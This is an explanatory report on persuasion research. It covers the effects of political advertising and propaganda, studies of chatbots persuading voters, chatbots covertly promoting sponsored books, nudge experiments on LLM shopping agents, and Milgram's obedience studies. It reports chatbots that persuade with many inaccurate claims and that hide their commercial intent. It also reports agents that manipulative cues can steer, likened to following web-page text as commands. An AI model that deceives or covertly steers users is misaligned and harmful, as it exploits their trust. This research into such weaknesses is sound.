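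Removing the political advertisements had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, trust in the election, turnout, donations or opinions of Donald Trump. The result for opinions of Trump ruled out any effect larger than 0.024 standard deviations. This is partly because few of the advertisements were meant to change anyone's mind. Campaigns showed them mainly to their own supporters, and 46% of the presidential advertisements were requests for donations, while 26% were meant to persuade.

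Allcott and colleagues counted a vote for the advertised candidate as +1 and a vote for the opponent as −1. On average, seeing the advertisements changed this count by 0.020 per person in the advertiser's favour (95% confidence interval −0.002 to 0.042), equivalent to about one person in a hundred changing sides. The advertising cost about $1.40 a person, so $1,000 would have bought about 14 net votes, though the data allow anything from slightly below zero to 30. An earlier estimate for television was about six votes per $1,000. The data are compatible with both useless advertising and a remarkably cheap way to win votes, and Allcott and colleagues do not conclude that the campaigns wasted their money.

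Any effect of political advertising seems to fade fast. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomly assigned digital advertisements to voting precincts and found a small effect on vote share. They cite several studies in which political persuasion wore off rapidly. In one of these, Gerber and colleagues (2011) randomised the timing of television advertisements for a governor of Texas and found a sizeable effect that had largely disappeared within about a week.

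### Propaganda that reached some places and missed others

Researchers cannot randomly assign who hears a government's propaganda, so economists have looked for cases in which something unrelated to politics, such as hills or the location of a transmitter, determined who could hear a broadcast.

*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared places with better and worse radio reception. While the Weimar government controlled political news on the radio, support for the Nazis grew more slowly in places with radio access. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the Nazis took over the broadcasts, and within weeks radio access increased Nazi support instead. Radio later helped the party recruit members and encouraged people to denounce Jews to the authorities. This reversal is strong evidence that the broadcasts themselves affected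 the vote, because lasting differences between places with good and bad reception would have pushed it the same way before and after the takeover.

Antisemitic broadcasts worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism, and had the opposite of the intended effect in places where it had historically been weak.

Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, studied RTLM, a Rwandan radio station that urged its listeners to attack the Tutsi minority before and during the 1994 genocide. Hills blocked the signal in some villages but not in similar villages nearby. By comparing them, Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 10% of the participation in the violence, or some 51,000 perpetrators, to the broadcasts. Militia violence also rose in villages without reception if neighbouring villages had it, and this indirect effect was larger than the direct one. An experiment that follows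 only the people who received a message would miss the indirect effect. The estimate assumes that, after adjustments for other differences between villages, the hills affected the killing only by blocking the signal.

The persuasion rates that DellaVigna and Gentzkow collected from other settings vary widely. The rate was 1.0% for posted cards urging people to vote and 15.6% for door-to-door canvassing. Extra clothing catalogues persuaded 4% to 7% of customers who would otherwise have bought nothing. For the arrival of Fox News on American cable television the rate was 11.6%, although the Republican vote share in the towns that received it rose by only about 0.4 percentage points. Relatively few people began watching because of the new service, so even a small change in the vote implies a large effect on those who did. The 11.6% depends heavily on the estimated number of these new viewers.

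### Why prior beliefs matter

The German results make more sense if listeners treat a message as evidence. Suppose a station is twice as likely to report a scandal that happened as one that did not. By the rules of probability, hearing the report should double the listener's odds that the scandal happened. Someone who thought the chance was 50% should move to 67%, but someone who thought it was 5% should move only to 9.5%. Both shifts are about 0.7 in log-odds. Small changes of wording add up in a similar way in a language model, except that the size of a listener's shift depends on how informative the report is.

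The size of the effect depends on how much the listener trusts the station. If a listener thinks the station would report the scandal whether or not it happened, the report is not evidence and should have no effect. If the listener thinks the station mostly lies about such things, the report should make the scandal less believable. This could be why the antisemitic broadcasts backfired in some places, although disgust at the broadcasts would explain it just as well.

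Evidence also moves people less when they already have plenty of it. By the autumn of 2016 most Americans had been hearing about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump for decades, so a 30-second advertisement added little. Coppock and colleagues expected advertisements to work better in the primaries, when voters knew less, but they estimated slightly larger effects in the general election, a difference that chance could explain.

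### Persuasion by chatbots

Unlike a poster, a chatbot can answer a person's particular objections. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, measured how much this helps. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

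In a British study, a 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by about 9. For GPT-4.5 the figures were 6.9 and 10.5. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found that neither conversation nor tailoring a message to its reader was clearly more persuasive than a generic text. The British sample was much larger, so it could detect smaller differences. Tailoring again had little effect, as giving the model personal information about the participant added only about 0.4 points.

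Hackenburg and colleagues told language models to persuade people using one of eight approaches, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the approaches, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

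Many of those claims were wrong. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts, and 78% otherwise. The inaccuracy does not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told another model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make things up, it became less accurate but not more persuasive. More likely, models that make a great many claims run out of well-supported ones.

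Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training could move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. They also estimated that 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate. The models they studied date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may move opinion further.

#### Elections

Opinions about presidential candidates are harder to move than opinions about single issues. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one of the two main candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, with more than 2,000 participants, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 0–100 scale after about six minutes (Bailey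 and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). Lin and colleagues found shifts of about 10 points in Canada and Poland.

Voting intentions moved less in the United States than in the other two countries. After the conversation, the share of Americans who said they would vote for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2.1 percentage points for Harris and 1.4 points for Trump. In Canada it rose by 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre. The comparable figure for an advertisement in 2016 was 0.7 points. Lin and colleagues also report larger differences, up to 9.8 points in Canada, between people who talked to chatbots on opposite sides. These differences combine the effects of both chatbots, so they cannot be compared with the effect of a single advertisement.

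David Rand, who worked on both chatbot projects, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect", though substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. The conversation lasted many times longer than an advertisement. The participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) calls the effect in a real campaign unclear. People who expect persuasion may resist it more, but the participants had also agreed to sit through the conversation, which many voters would not do.

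As in Britain, much of the persuasive effect came from facts. When Lin and colleagues told the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by about 78% in Poland.

#### How much remains after a month

About a third of the American effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). In Britain, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month, or between three and four points of the original nine. These effects lasted much longer than those of the Texas television advertisements. Perhaps this is because people remember arguments from a conversation, while an advertisement mostly leaves a mood, but neither experiment establishes this.

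Unlike a language model, a person remembers some of a message afterwards and may repeat it to a neighbour. The paraphrased story that reversed Qwen3-8B's moral judgment, for example, has no effect on the model's next conversation unless someone puts it into the input again.

#### Whether chatbots outdo people

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that directly compared how well language models and humans persuade. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of the models, which is practically nothing, so the comparison with advertisements should not be read as showing that chatbots persuade better than humans do. Results varied widely between studies. The combination of model, type of conversation and subject appeared to account for most of the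 variation, though seven studies are too few to be sure.

Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and the models they cover run from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so their result is out of date as a measure of what chatbots can do. It still suggests that much of chatbots' advantage over advertisements comes from conversation itself. Canvassers at the door also had a far higher persuasion rate than cards sent by post. A campaign has to recruit and pay canvassers, but it can run a chatbot for millions of voters at once.

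#### Sponsored products

All these experiments measured what people said they thought or intended. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured an actual choice. They asked 2,012 people who often read e-books to pick one from a large catalogue, which they would receive after the study. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top. Others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models either just listed sponsored books first or also tried to persuade participants to choose them.

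Salvi and colleagues use "persuasion rate" for the share of people who chose a sponsored book. In the table, the term instead has the same meaning as earlier in this report, with the search page as the control. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no promotion scores zero.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Persuasion rate | Detection score |
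|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | – | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 6% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 50% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 43% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades and hides its intent | 40.7% | 24% | 9.5% |

A persuasion rate of 50% is far above any that this section has cited from DellaVigna and Gentzkow's collection. The quality of the books cannot explain it, because the sponsored ones were chosen at random. Nor can the chat format, since listing sponsored books first in a chat made little difference. The persuasive chatbot both chose which books to recommend and was the main source of information about them, so readers saw no competing message. The stakes were also low, since many readers would be happy with any of several books, and a little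 persuasion is enough to sway someone who is nearly indifferent.

The "Sponsored" labels had no statistically significant effect on choices, even though the researchers had also warned these participants in advance. Hiding the intent made the chatbot less persuasive, but it was still much more persuasive than the search page, and only about 15% of people noticed any bias.

Participants could then exchange their book for one dollar. About a third kept it in every condition, so people the chatbot had persuaded valued their books about as much as the others did. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored and offered the exchange again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasive conditions and by 1.2 points on the search page, where the change could be due to chance. Most of those who had kept a book still wanted it. Some evidently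 felt misled, but the chatbot may have helped others find books they liked.

### Are people hard to fool?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most observers think. He thinks humans evolved ways to check messages, because communication would be useless to a species that believed everything it heard. People compare a claim with what they already believe, judge the arguments for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and has an interest in lying. When in doubt, they usually stick with their own view. On this account, mass persuasion mostly fails, and propaganda works best when it tells people what they already think.

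Mercier adds that many false beliefs have little effect on what people do. Large numbers of Americans said they believed a rumour that a pizzeria in Washington was holding children captive. One man went there with a rifle to free them, but most of the others did nothing, which would be surprising if they sincerely believed that children were in danger.

Much of the evidence fits his account. Advertising for familiar brands barely affects sales, Nazi broadcasts failed where the audience did not share the Nazis' prejudice, and chatbots are much less persuasive when they cannot cite facts. People who move towards a position after hearing evidence for it are behaving sensibly.

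The chatbot experiments also show a weakness in these defences. Someone in a nine-minute conversation can judge whether a claim is relevant and consistent, but usually cannot check whether it is true. The models that made the most claims were among the most persuasive, even though they were less accurate. In the bookshop experiment, readers who were told of the speaker's interests chose sponsored books nearly as often as readers who were not, although knowing those interests should have been the most helpful defence.

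Rwanda is a harder case for Mercier. He can reply that RTLM built on existing hatred and that most of the killing would have happened without it, as Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate implies. But even if propaganda persuades only people who already lean towards violence, it may still determine whether they act. The claim that people mostly believe what fits their views is about belief rather than action, so it offers little reassurance when those views are already dangerous.

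### What small average effects can hide

A small effect on each person can add up to a large total. If an advertisement moves voting intentions by 0.7 points and a million people see it, 7,000 votes change, which could decide a close election. The true effect in 2016 may have been anywhere from zero to 2 points, or up to 20,000 votes per million people. Rival campaigns' advertisements also offset much of each other's effect, so a campaign that stopped advertising might lose more votes than these averages suggest.

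A small average effect could also come from a few people who react strongly. A mean shift of 1.2 points could result from every viewer moving by 1.2 points, or from 3% moving by 40 points and the rest not moving. Coppock and colleagues found no sign of such a group when they compared parties and states, but they could not see which individuals had moved. Allcott and colleagues found no detectable effect on the attitudes or votes of people likely to see the most political advertisements. The small benefit of tailoring messages in the British experiments also suggests that the same arguments work about equally well on most people.

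The evidence of uneven effects on turnout is better. Among Trump supporters who were already completely certain to vote, those who had talked to the pro-Trump chatbot rated their likelihood of voting only 0.8 points higher than those who had talked to the pro-Harris one. The difference was 4.0 points among less certain Trump supporters, and the corresponding difference among less certain Harris supporters was 5.2 points. This unevenness is hard to see in the average because most participants were already at the top of the scale.

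The most serious gap in the evidence is the effect of long exposure. People in a control group have usually seen thousands of advertisements before the experiment begins, so researchers measure only the effect of a few more or a few fewer. They cannot randomly assign people to grow up with propaganda. *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) instead compares Germans of different ages, using surveys from 1996 and 2006 that asked about their views of Jews. Those who had grown up under the Nazis, with propaganda at school, in the Hitler Youth and on the radio, were two to three times as likely as the population as a whole to hold extreme antisemitic views. The war and its aftermath also shaped that generation, so propaganda may not explain the whole difference. But people born just before or just after that generation were less antisemitic, and the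 increase was greatest in districts that had supported antisemitic parties before 1914, where people were readier to believe the propaganda. The effect was still visible more than fifty years after the propaganda had stopped.

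## Defaults, suggestions and highlighted options

A shop can change what people buy, without giving them any argument, by preselecting one product, recommending one, or making one easier to look into. These changes are called nudges if every option stays available on roughly the same terms. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) tested four kinds of nudge on 14 language models, using a game that psychologists had built for people. Most of the models followed the nudges more readily than people did, but the strongest models behaved much like people.

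### A game with hidden prizes

Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths designed the game for *Optimal Nudging for Cognitively Bounded Agents* (2023). Their earlier paper, *Optimal nudging* (2020), treats a nudge as a change in how much effort thinking takes. If people weigh the benefit of examining an option against the effort it takes, anyone who makes one fact easier to find can change their decision. The game measures this effort by deducting points for each piece of information a player looks up.

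A player sees a table with a column for each basket and a row for each type of prize. The player knows how many points each type of prize is worth, and these values always add up to 30. Each cell hides the number of prizes of that type in that basket, which can be anything from 0 to 10 and averages 5. The player can reveal as many cells as they like, but usually loses two points for each one. They then pick one basket and score the value of its prizes minus the points lost. People played on a screen and earned a cent for every 30 points. The models received the table as text and called one function to reveal a cell and another to select a basket.

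The instructions include a worked example, which Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, reproduce in an earlier version of their study. The player has paid six points to reveal three cells:

| Prize | Basket 1 | Basket 2 | Basket 3 | Basket 4 | Basket 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, worth 23 points | ? | 4 | ? | 5 | ? |
| B, worth 7 points | ? | ? | 3 | ? | ? |

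The player picks Basket 4, which holds five A prizes and four B prizes. They are worth 5 × 23 + 4 × 7 = 143 points, so the player scores 137.

The player gained very little by spending six points. Since a hidden cell averages 5, they could expect 5 × 23 + 5 × 7 = 150 points from Basket 4, the same as from Baskets 1 and 5, which they had not looked into. A blind choice at the start would also have had an expected value of 150. If the A cell in Basket 4 had shown an 8, the basket's expected value would have risen to 219. Good play therefore means spending points to reveal a few cells in the most valuable row and then stopping. Random choices earn 150 points on average and the best possible strategy about 184.

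Each nudge changes this game slightly. In the default version, before revealing anything, the player could accept the basket with the most prizes in total, whatever they were worth. That basket is a good guess on average but can be a poor choice when the values are unequal. With the values above, a basket with two A prizes and ten B prizes has more prizes than one with seven A and three B, but the first is worth 116 points and the second 182.

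In the suggestion version, a message recommended a random basket and revealed its highest number for free. The message came either at the start or after the player had made a provisional choice, in which case it introduced an extra basket. In the highlighting version, players lost one point instead of three when they revealed a cell in one random row. This helped if that row was the most valuable, and otherwise drew attention to the wrong place. In the fourth version, six cells were visible at the start, and the researchers varied how useful those cells were.

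### How people and models responded

Cherep and colleagues compared the models with the people in the original study. Each model played at least 300 rounds with each type of nudge.

| Response | People | Models that responded more strongly | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the default basket | 88% | Six models at 99–100%, one at 94% | o3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and both Gemini 2.5 models did not differ detectably from people |
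| Chose a basket suggested early | 35% | Eight models | o3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not differ detectably |
| Chose a basket suggested late | 25% | Many models, at 42–77% | Gemini 2.5 Flash at 13%, o3 Mini at 7% |
| Looked first at the highlighted row when it was the most valuable | 94% | – | GPT-3.5 Turbo at 24%, Claude 3 Haiku at 1% |
| Looked first at the highlighted row when it was not | 57% | Eight models, at 83–100% | o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not differ detectably |

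The default also had a strong effect on people. They chose a basket 88% of the time when it was the default and 51% of the time when there was no default, which gives a persuasion rate of about 76%. In log-odds, the increase from 88% to 99% is larger than the increase from 51% to 88%.

But accepting the default was usually a good idea. People averaged 161 points without a default and 175 with one. In the earlier version of the study, models that accepted it every time earned about 179.5. People in that version accepted the default at the start about equally often whether or not it was the best basket, so they weren't checking it very carefully either. The results show that many models accept defaults more often than people do, but not that they make worse choices.

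Random suggestions are a better test. A player who ignored an early suggestion would still pick that basket about one time in six. It is reasonable to accept suggestions somewhat more often than that, because the free cell is informative and a basket known to contain eight prizes worth 19 points each is attractive. But the models seem to have used this information poorly. People earned 171 to 174 points in rounds with suggestions, while most models earned between 137 and 166.

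The timing of a suggestion also mattered more than it should have, because a random basket is worth the same whenever somebody recommends it. o3 Mini accepted early suggestions more often than people did and late ones much less often. A model that hardly ever accepts late suggestions is still reacting to irrelevant timing, even though it may look hard to influence.

The misleading highlights are the clearest case of a cue leading models to the wrong place. People looked first at the highlighted row much less often when it was not the most valuable, but most models adjusted little or not at all. Looking there first was not always a mistake, because the highlighted cells cost less. That discount also changes the payoffs slightly, which makes highlighting the least pure of the nudges.

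Cherep and colleagues tried two common remedies. They asked the models to reason step by step, and in another condition showed them a dozen rounds that people had played. Some models then searched the table more as people do, but most were still easier to nudge than people.

Half of the 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the study's conclusion that models are "typically much more sensitive" partly reflects older models. But GPT-5 Mini, a cheaper model released alongside GPT-5, still chose the default 99% of the time and followed 95% of the misleading highlights. Businesses that run many agents have a strong incentive to use cheaper models.

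Nobody has established why models are so easy to nudge. People are usually thought to accept defaults because it saves effort, but a model does not get tired or bored. In the earlier version of the study, Cherep and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may teach models to go along with whatever they read. On this view, a model treats "consider basket 6" somewhat like an instruction, just as it can follow a sentence on a web page as if it were a command.

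### Why equal scores can hide different behaviour

GPT-3.5 Turbo usually picked a basket without revealing anything, while GPT-4o Mini often paid to uncover whole rows or columns. Without a default, they averaged 146 and 143 points respectively, slightly worse than random choice. With a default, both earned about 179 points, a little more than people did.

In the default rounds, these two models scored at least as well as people because they accepted the default, which the researchers had selected by a rule. Both would have accepted a bad default basket just as readily, so their scores don't show that they choose as well as people. Cherep and colleagues found that models and people frequently differed more in how they searched, or in how they responded to nudges, than in their scores.

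The fourth kind of nudge recommends nothing, so it helps to distinguish good use of information from mere compliance. Six cells were visible at the start of every round, three of them always chosen at random. Depending on the condition, the other three were also random, held the most extreme numbers, or were those that a model of human thinking had identified as most helpful. People's scores rose across these conditions from 163 to 170 to 175. GPT-5's scores rose from 172 to 177 to 180, so it evidently used the better information. GPT-4o Mini's scores stayed between 130 and 138 in all three.

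A customer who judges a shopping agent by its purchases faces the same difficulty. As long as the shops it visits recommend good products, an agent that accepts every recommendation will do as well as one that checks them. The customer can tell the two apart only when a shop recommends something bad.

### What extra reasoning changed and cost

Developers can usually set how much a reasoning model writes to itself before it acts. Cherep and colleagues varied this setting for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 chose the default 99% of the time. With medium reasoning, all three models chose the default less often than people did. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 also accepted 64% of early suggestions and 13% of late ones. More reasoning reduced this gap to a human level.

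The results for misleading highlights were less consistent. GPT-5 followed them less often as it reasoned more, but Gemini 2.5 Pro followed them more often with medium reasoning than with low.

The improvement was expensive. In the default game, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much to run with low reasoning as with minimal reasoning, and over 100 times as much with medium reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much when a default was present, perhaps because it reasoned more to evaluate the default. Cherep and colleagues estimate that making an agent as easy to nudge as a person in this way could add hundreds or thousands of dollars to its monthly bill if it makes thousands of decisions a day.

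Reasoning also does not weaken every kind of nudge. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested agents that operate a web browser. The researchers built a small online grocery based on an earlier experiment with people, and asked agents to choose one of two products in each of six categories for a meal with friends. One group saw no nudge, a second found one product in each pair already selected, and a third saw one product labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers switched which product received the nudge, so agents that ignored it would choose the nudged product half the time.

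They ran 3,600 agents on six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning either off or set to high:

| Nudge | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 49% |
| Preselected product | 92% | 86% |
| Customer satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

Reasoning roughly halved the odds that an agent would keep the preselected product and multiplied the odds that it would choose the labelled one by 1.7. These effects varied widely between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 84% of the time without reasoning and 48% with it, which is no better than chance. The increase in choices of the labelled product came mainly from the smaller models. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, chose it 91% of the time without reasoning and 99% with it. Some of the larger models already chose it nearly 100% of the time without reasoning, so their rates could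 barely rise.

Halimeh and colleagues had predicted this pattern from a theory that people think in two ways, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. In this theory, a default works best on someone who is not thinking much, while a fact about other customers can work only on someone who takes it in. They conclude that reasoning changes what an agent is susceptible to but does not remove its susceptibility.

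A less worrying reading of the same numbers is that the agents reasoned well. Preselection is almost no evidence of a product's quality, but high customer satisfaction is a good reason to buy it. The agents knew nothing about the user's tastes and could not have known that the researchers had placed the labels arbitrarily. An agent that reasons well should give less weight to the preselection and more to the label. The danger is that a dishonest shop can write a false label, and an agent cannot detect this by reasoning about what the label means.

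### Shopping with ratings and prices

In real shops, an agent has other information to use when choosing. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) opened two product pages in a simulated shop and asked each of 17 models to put the better product in the cart. They either added a line below one product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!", or left both pages unchanged. Thirty people each made 50 choices between the same pairs.

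The nudges raised people's probability of choosing a product by 9.9 percentage points. Eight of the 17 models responded more strongly than that and nine less strongly, so the comparison is much closer than the paper's summary suggests. The dramatic effects on models come from further tests, in which the researchers matched the products' ratings and then their prices as well. People did not take part in those. The table gives the effect of a nudge in percentage points:

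| | Original products | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 34.4 | 62.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 |
| People | 9.9 | – | – |

When the ratings differed, GPT-5 mostly chose the higher-rated product. When they were equal, it chose the cheaper one, and when the prices were equal too, the nudge often determined its choice. This resembles applying tie-breakers in order more than weighing advantages against each other. For most models, a one-point difference in rating or a doubling of the price had surprisingly little more effect than a small difference.

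Models differed from people much more in their use of ratings than in their response to nudges. A higher rating made o4 Mini 81 percentage points more likely to choose a product, but had no detectable effect on people. A few models followed even cruder rules. GPT-4.1 Nano, for example, was about 89 percentage points more likely to choose a product when that product appeared first, and nothing else on the page had much effect on its choice.

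The people may have had their own tastes, or may not have cared much about products they were not going to receive. An agent with no information about its user can rely only on the page. When Cherep and colleagues added a sentence about the user to the prompt, the six models they tested behaved very differently. When the user was described as distrusting expert recommendations, nudges that cited experts had almost no effect. When the user was described as valuing them highly, the models followed these nudges nearly every time, even when the other product was cheaper or had better ratings.

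The wording of the nudge also mattered. The most effective line said that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a product review site, and this line also seems to have accounted for most of the effect on people. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" came second, although it is really a better price and not a nudge.

Pictures can have similar effects. On the project's web page, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a later experiment in which they edited product images to sway models that accept images as input. The edits also swayed people.

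Sellers may already be adapting to agents. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh analysed more than six million Etsy product listings and found that, after the release of ChatGPT, the listings contained more information that could influence an AI agent's selection. This does not prove that sellers had agents in mind, since many may simply have started using ChatGPT to write their listings. In *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026), Manuel Cherep says that developers can potentially detect and remove deliberate attacks, but that "nudges will always exist".

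### How strongly nudges affect people

The claim that models are more sensitive than people depends on how sensitive people are, and researchers disagree about this. The dispute began with a 2022 review by Mertens and colleagues. According to *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, a later overview, the review combined more than 440 effects from over 200 studies. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations, which is roughly equivalent to raising the share of people who make a choice from 50% to 69%.

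Mertens and colleagues noticed signs of *publication bias*, the tendency of journals to publish studies that found an effect over those that did not, but considered it moderate. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, thought it was severe. They reanalysed the data with a method that checks for a surplus of statistically significant results and for a tendency of small, imprecise studies to report larger effects than big ones. The second pattern arises if small studies get published only when they find large effects. The method then estimates what the average effect would be without these distortions.

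The correction lowered the average effect from 0.43 to 0.04, and an effect of 0.04 is equivalent to a rise from 50% to about 52%. Maier and colleagues concluded that no evidence remained that nudges work. The corrected data didn't show that nudges fail either, because they fitted an average effect of zero about as well as a real one. When the researchers kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate was 0.11 and the data slightly favoured a real effect.

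The results also differed by type of nudge. The evidence was strongly against any average effect for nudges that provide information. For changes to the structure of a choice, which include defaults, the corrected estimate was 0.12, with an uncertainty range of 0 to 0.43. Another review, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023), reports an average effect of 0.58 for defaults and 0.27 for highlighted information. The estimate for defaults is based on only 14 results and has an uncertainty range of 0.17 to 1.00.

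An average near zero can hide some nudges that work well and others that do nothing or backfire. Maier and colleagues found signs of such variation in nearly every area they examined. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) make a similar point in the title of another reply to Mertens and colleagues, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*.

Government trials can help avoid publication bias, because an office that keeps records of all its trials also has those that failed. In 2022, Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos collected the trials of two large American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for public bodies. Nudges seem to work on average, but much less than in published studies. The average nudge in these trials raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of studies from academic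 journals.

By these standards, the default in the basket game had a very large effect on people. The rise from 51% to 88% is equivalent to about 1.1 standard deviations, nearly twice the average for defaults in the 2023 review. The effect was probably so large because the default was usually a good basket and looking for a better one used up points. The 9.9-point effect in the shopping experiment is closer to the journal average, but the experiment had only 30 people, so the true figure could be much smaller or larger.

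If a typical nudge moves people by only a point or two in everyday life, the gap between people and many of the models may be wider than these experiments suggest. But the effects on models may be overstated too. Researchers who find that a model ignores nudges may also have trouble publishing the result, and nobody has yet collected a complete set of trials on agents making real purchases.

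## Orders from an authority

An order comes from someone who claims a right to be obeyed, such as an officer or a manager, so refusing it means defying that person, whereas people can ignore a nudge without offending anyone. The psychologist Stanley Milgram ran the best-known experiments on orders. In the first he published, 65% of people gave what they thought was a 450-volt shock to a stranger. In two recent versions with language models, the figures were 20% and 79%, and much of the gap between them probably comes from the choice of models and the set-up. In a simpler experiment, models complied far more often than people with the same written requests to cheat.

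### Milgram's experiment

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) reports on 40 men from in and around New Haven, Connecticut, who had volunteered for a study of memory and learning at Yale University. Each man met an experimenter in a grey technician's coat and a mild-mannered accountant who posed as another volunteer. Both worked for Milgram. The man and the accountant drew slips of paper to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner, but both slips said "Teacher" so that the accountant would always be the learner.

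The learner sat strapped into a chair in the next room, with an electrode on his wrist. The teacher had a machine with 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. Labels on the switches ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". The learner never received any shocks, but each teacher first got a real one of 45 volts, which helped to convince him that the machine worked. The teacher then tested the learner's memory for pairs of words. After every wrong answer, the teacher had to announce the voltage and give a shock, moving up one switch each time.

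The learner followed a script, with about three wrong answers for each right one. He did not protest until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. After the next shock the learner pounded again, and then the teacher heard nothing more from him.

If the teacher balked, the experimenter urged him on with up to four set phrases, which Milgram called prods. The first was "Please continue" or "Please go on". If that failed, the experimenter said "The experiment requires that you continue", then "It is absolutely essential that you continue", and finally "You have no other choice, you must go on". The experiment ended if the teacher still refused. If he continued but balked again later, the experimenter started again from the first prod.

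Milgram had asked 14 psychology students to predict the outcome, and on average they expected about 1% of people to reach 450 volts. Of the 40 men, 26 did. Nobody stopped before 300 volts, where five men refused to continue. Four more stopped after 315 volts, and the other five between 330 and 375. Many of those who obeyed were plainly distressed. Men sweated, trembled and stuttered, and 14 of the 40 had fits of nervous laughter, one so violent that the experimenter had to end the session.

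Milgram later ran many variations. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) combined 21 of them and found that 43.6% of the 740 participants continued to the highest shock. The rate depended on, among other things, how directive and legitimate the experimenter was, how far he was from the teacher, and how close the teacher was to the learner.

### Which urgings worked

Only the last of the four prods is plainly an order. The first is a polite request, and the next two appeal to the needs of the experiment. In 2009, the psychologist Jerry Burger published a partial replication that stopped at 150 volts to spare the participants. He and two colleagues later found that the more a prod resembled an order, the less likely people were to follow it, and that nobody continued after the fourth. Robbins concludes in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned* that participants "obeyed everything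 except orders".

This finding is weaker than it looks, because the experimenter used the fourth prod only on people who had just refused three times and so were the least likely to give in to anything. A better test is to give different prods to different people at random. The psychologist Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) and two colleagues did this online in 2014, when they asked people to describe increasingly pleasant groups in negative words. An appeal to science kept people going longest, and the outright order worked worst. But choosing negative words on a screen is very different from shocking a man in the next room. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* rejects one online study of obedience because the study's participants faced no moral dilemma, did no harm and felt no real pressure from an authority.

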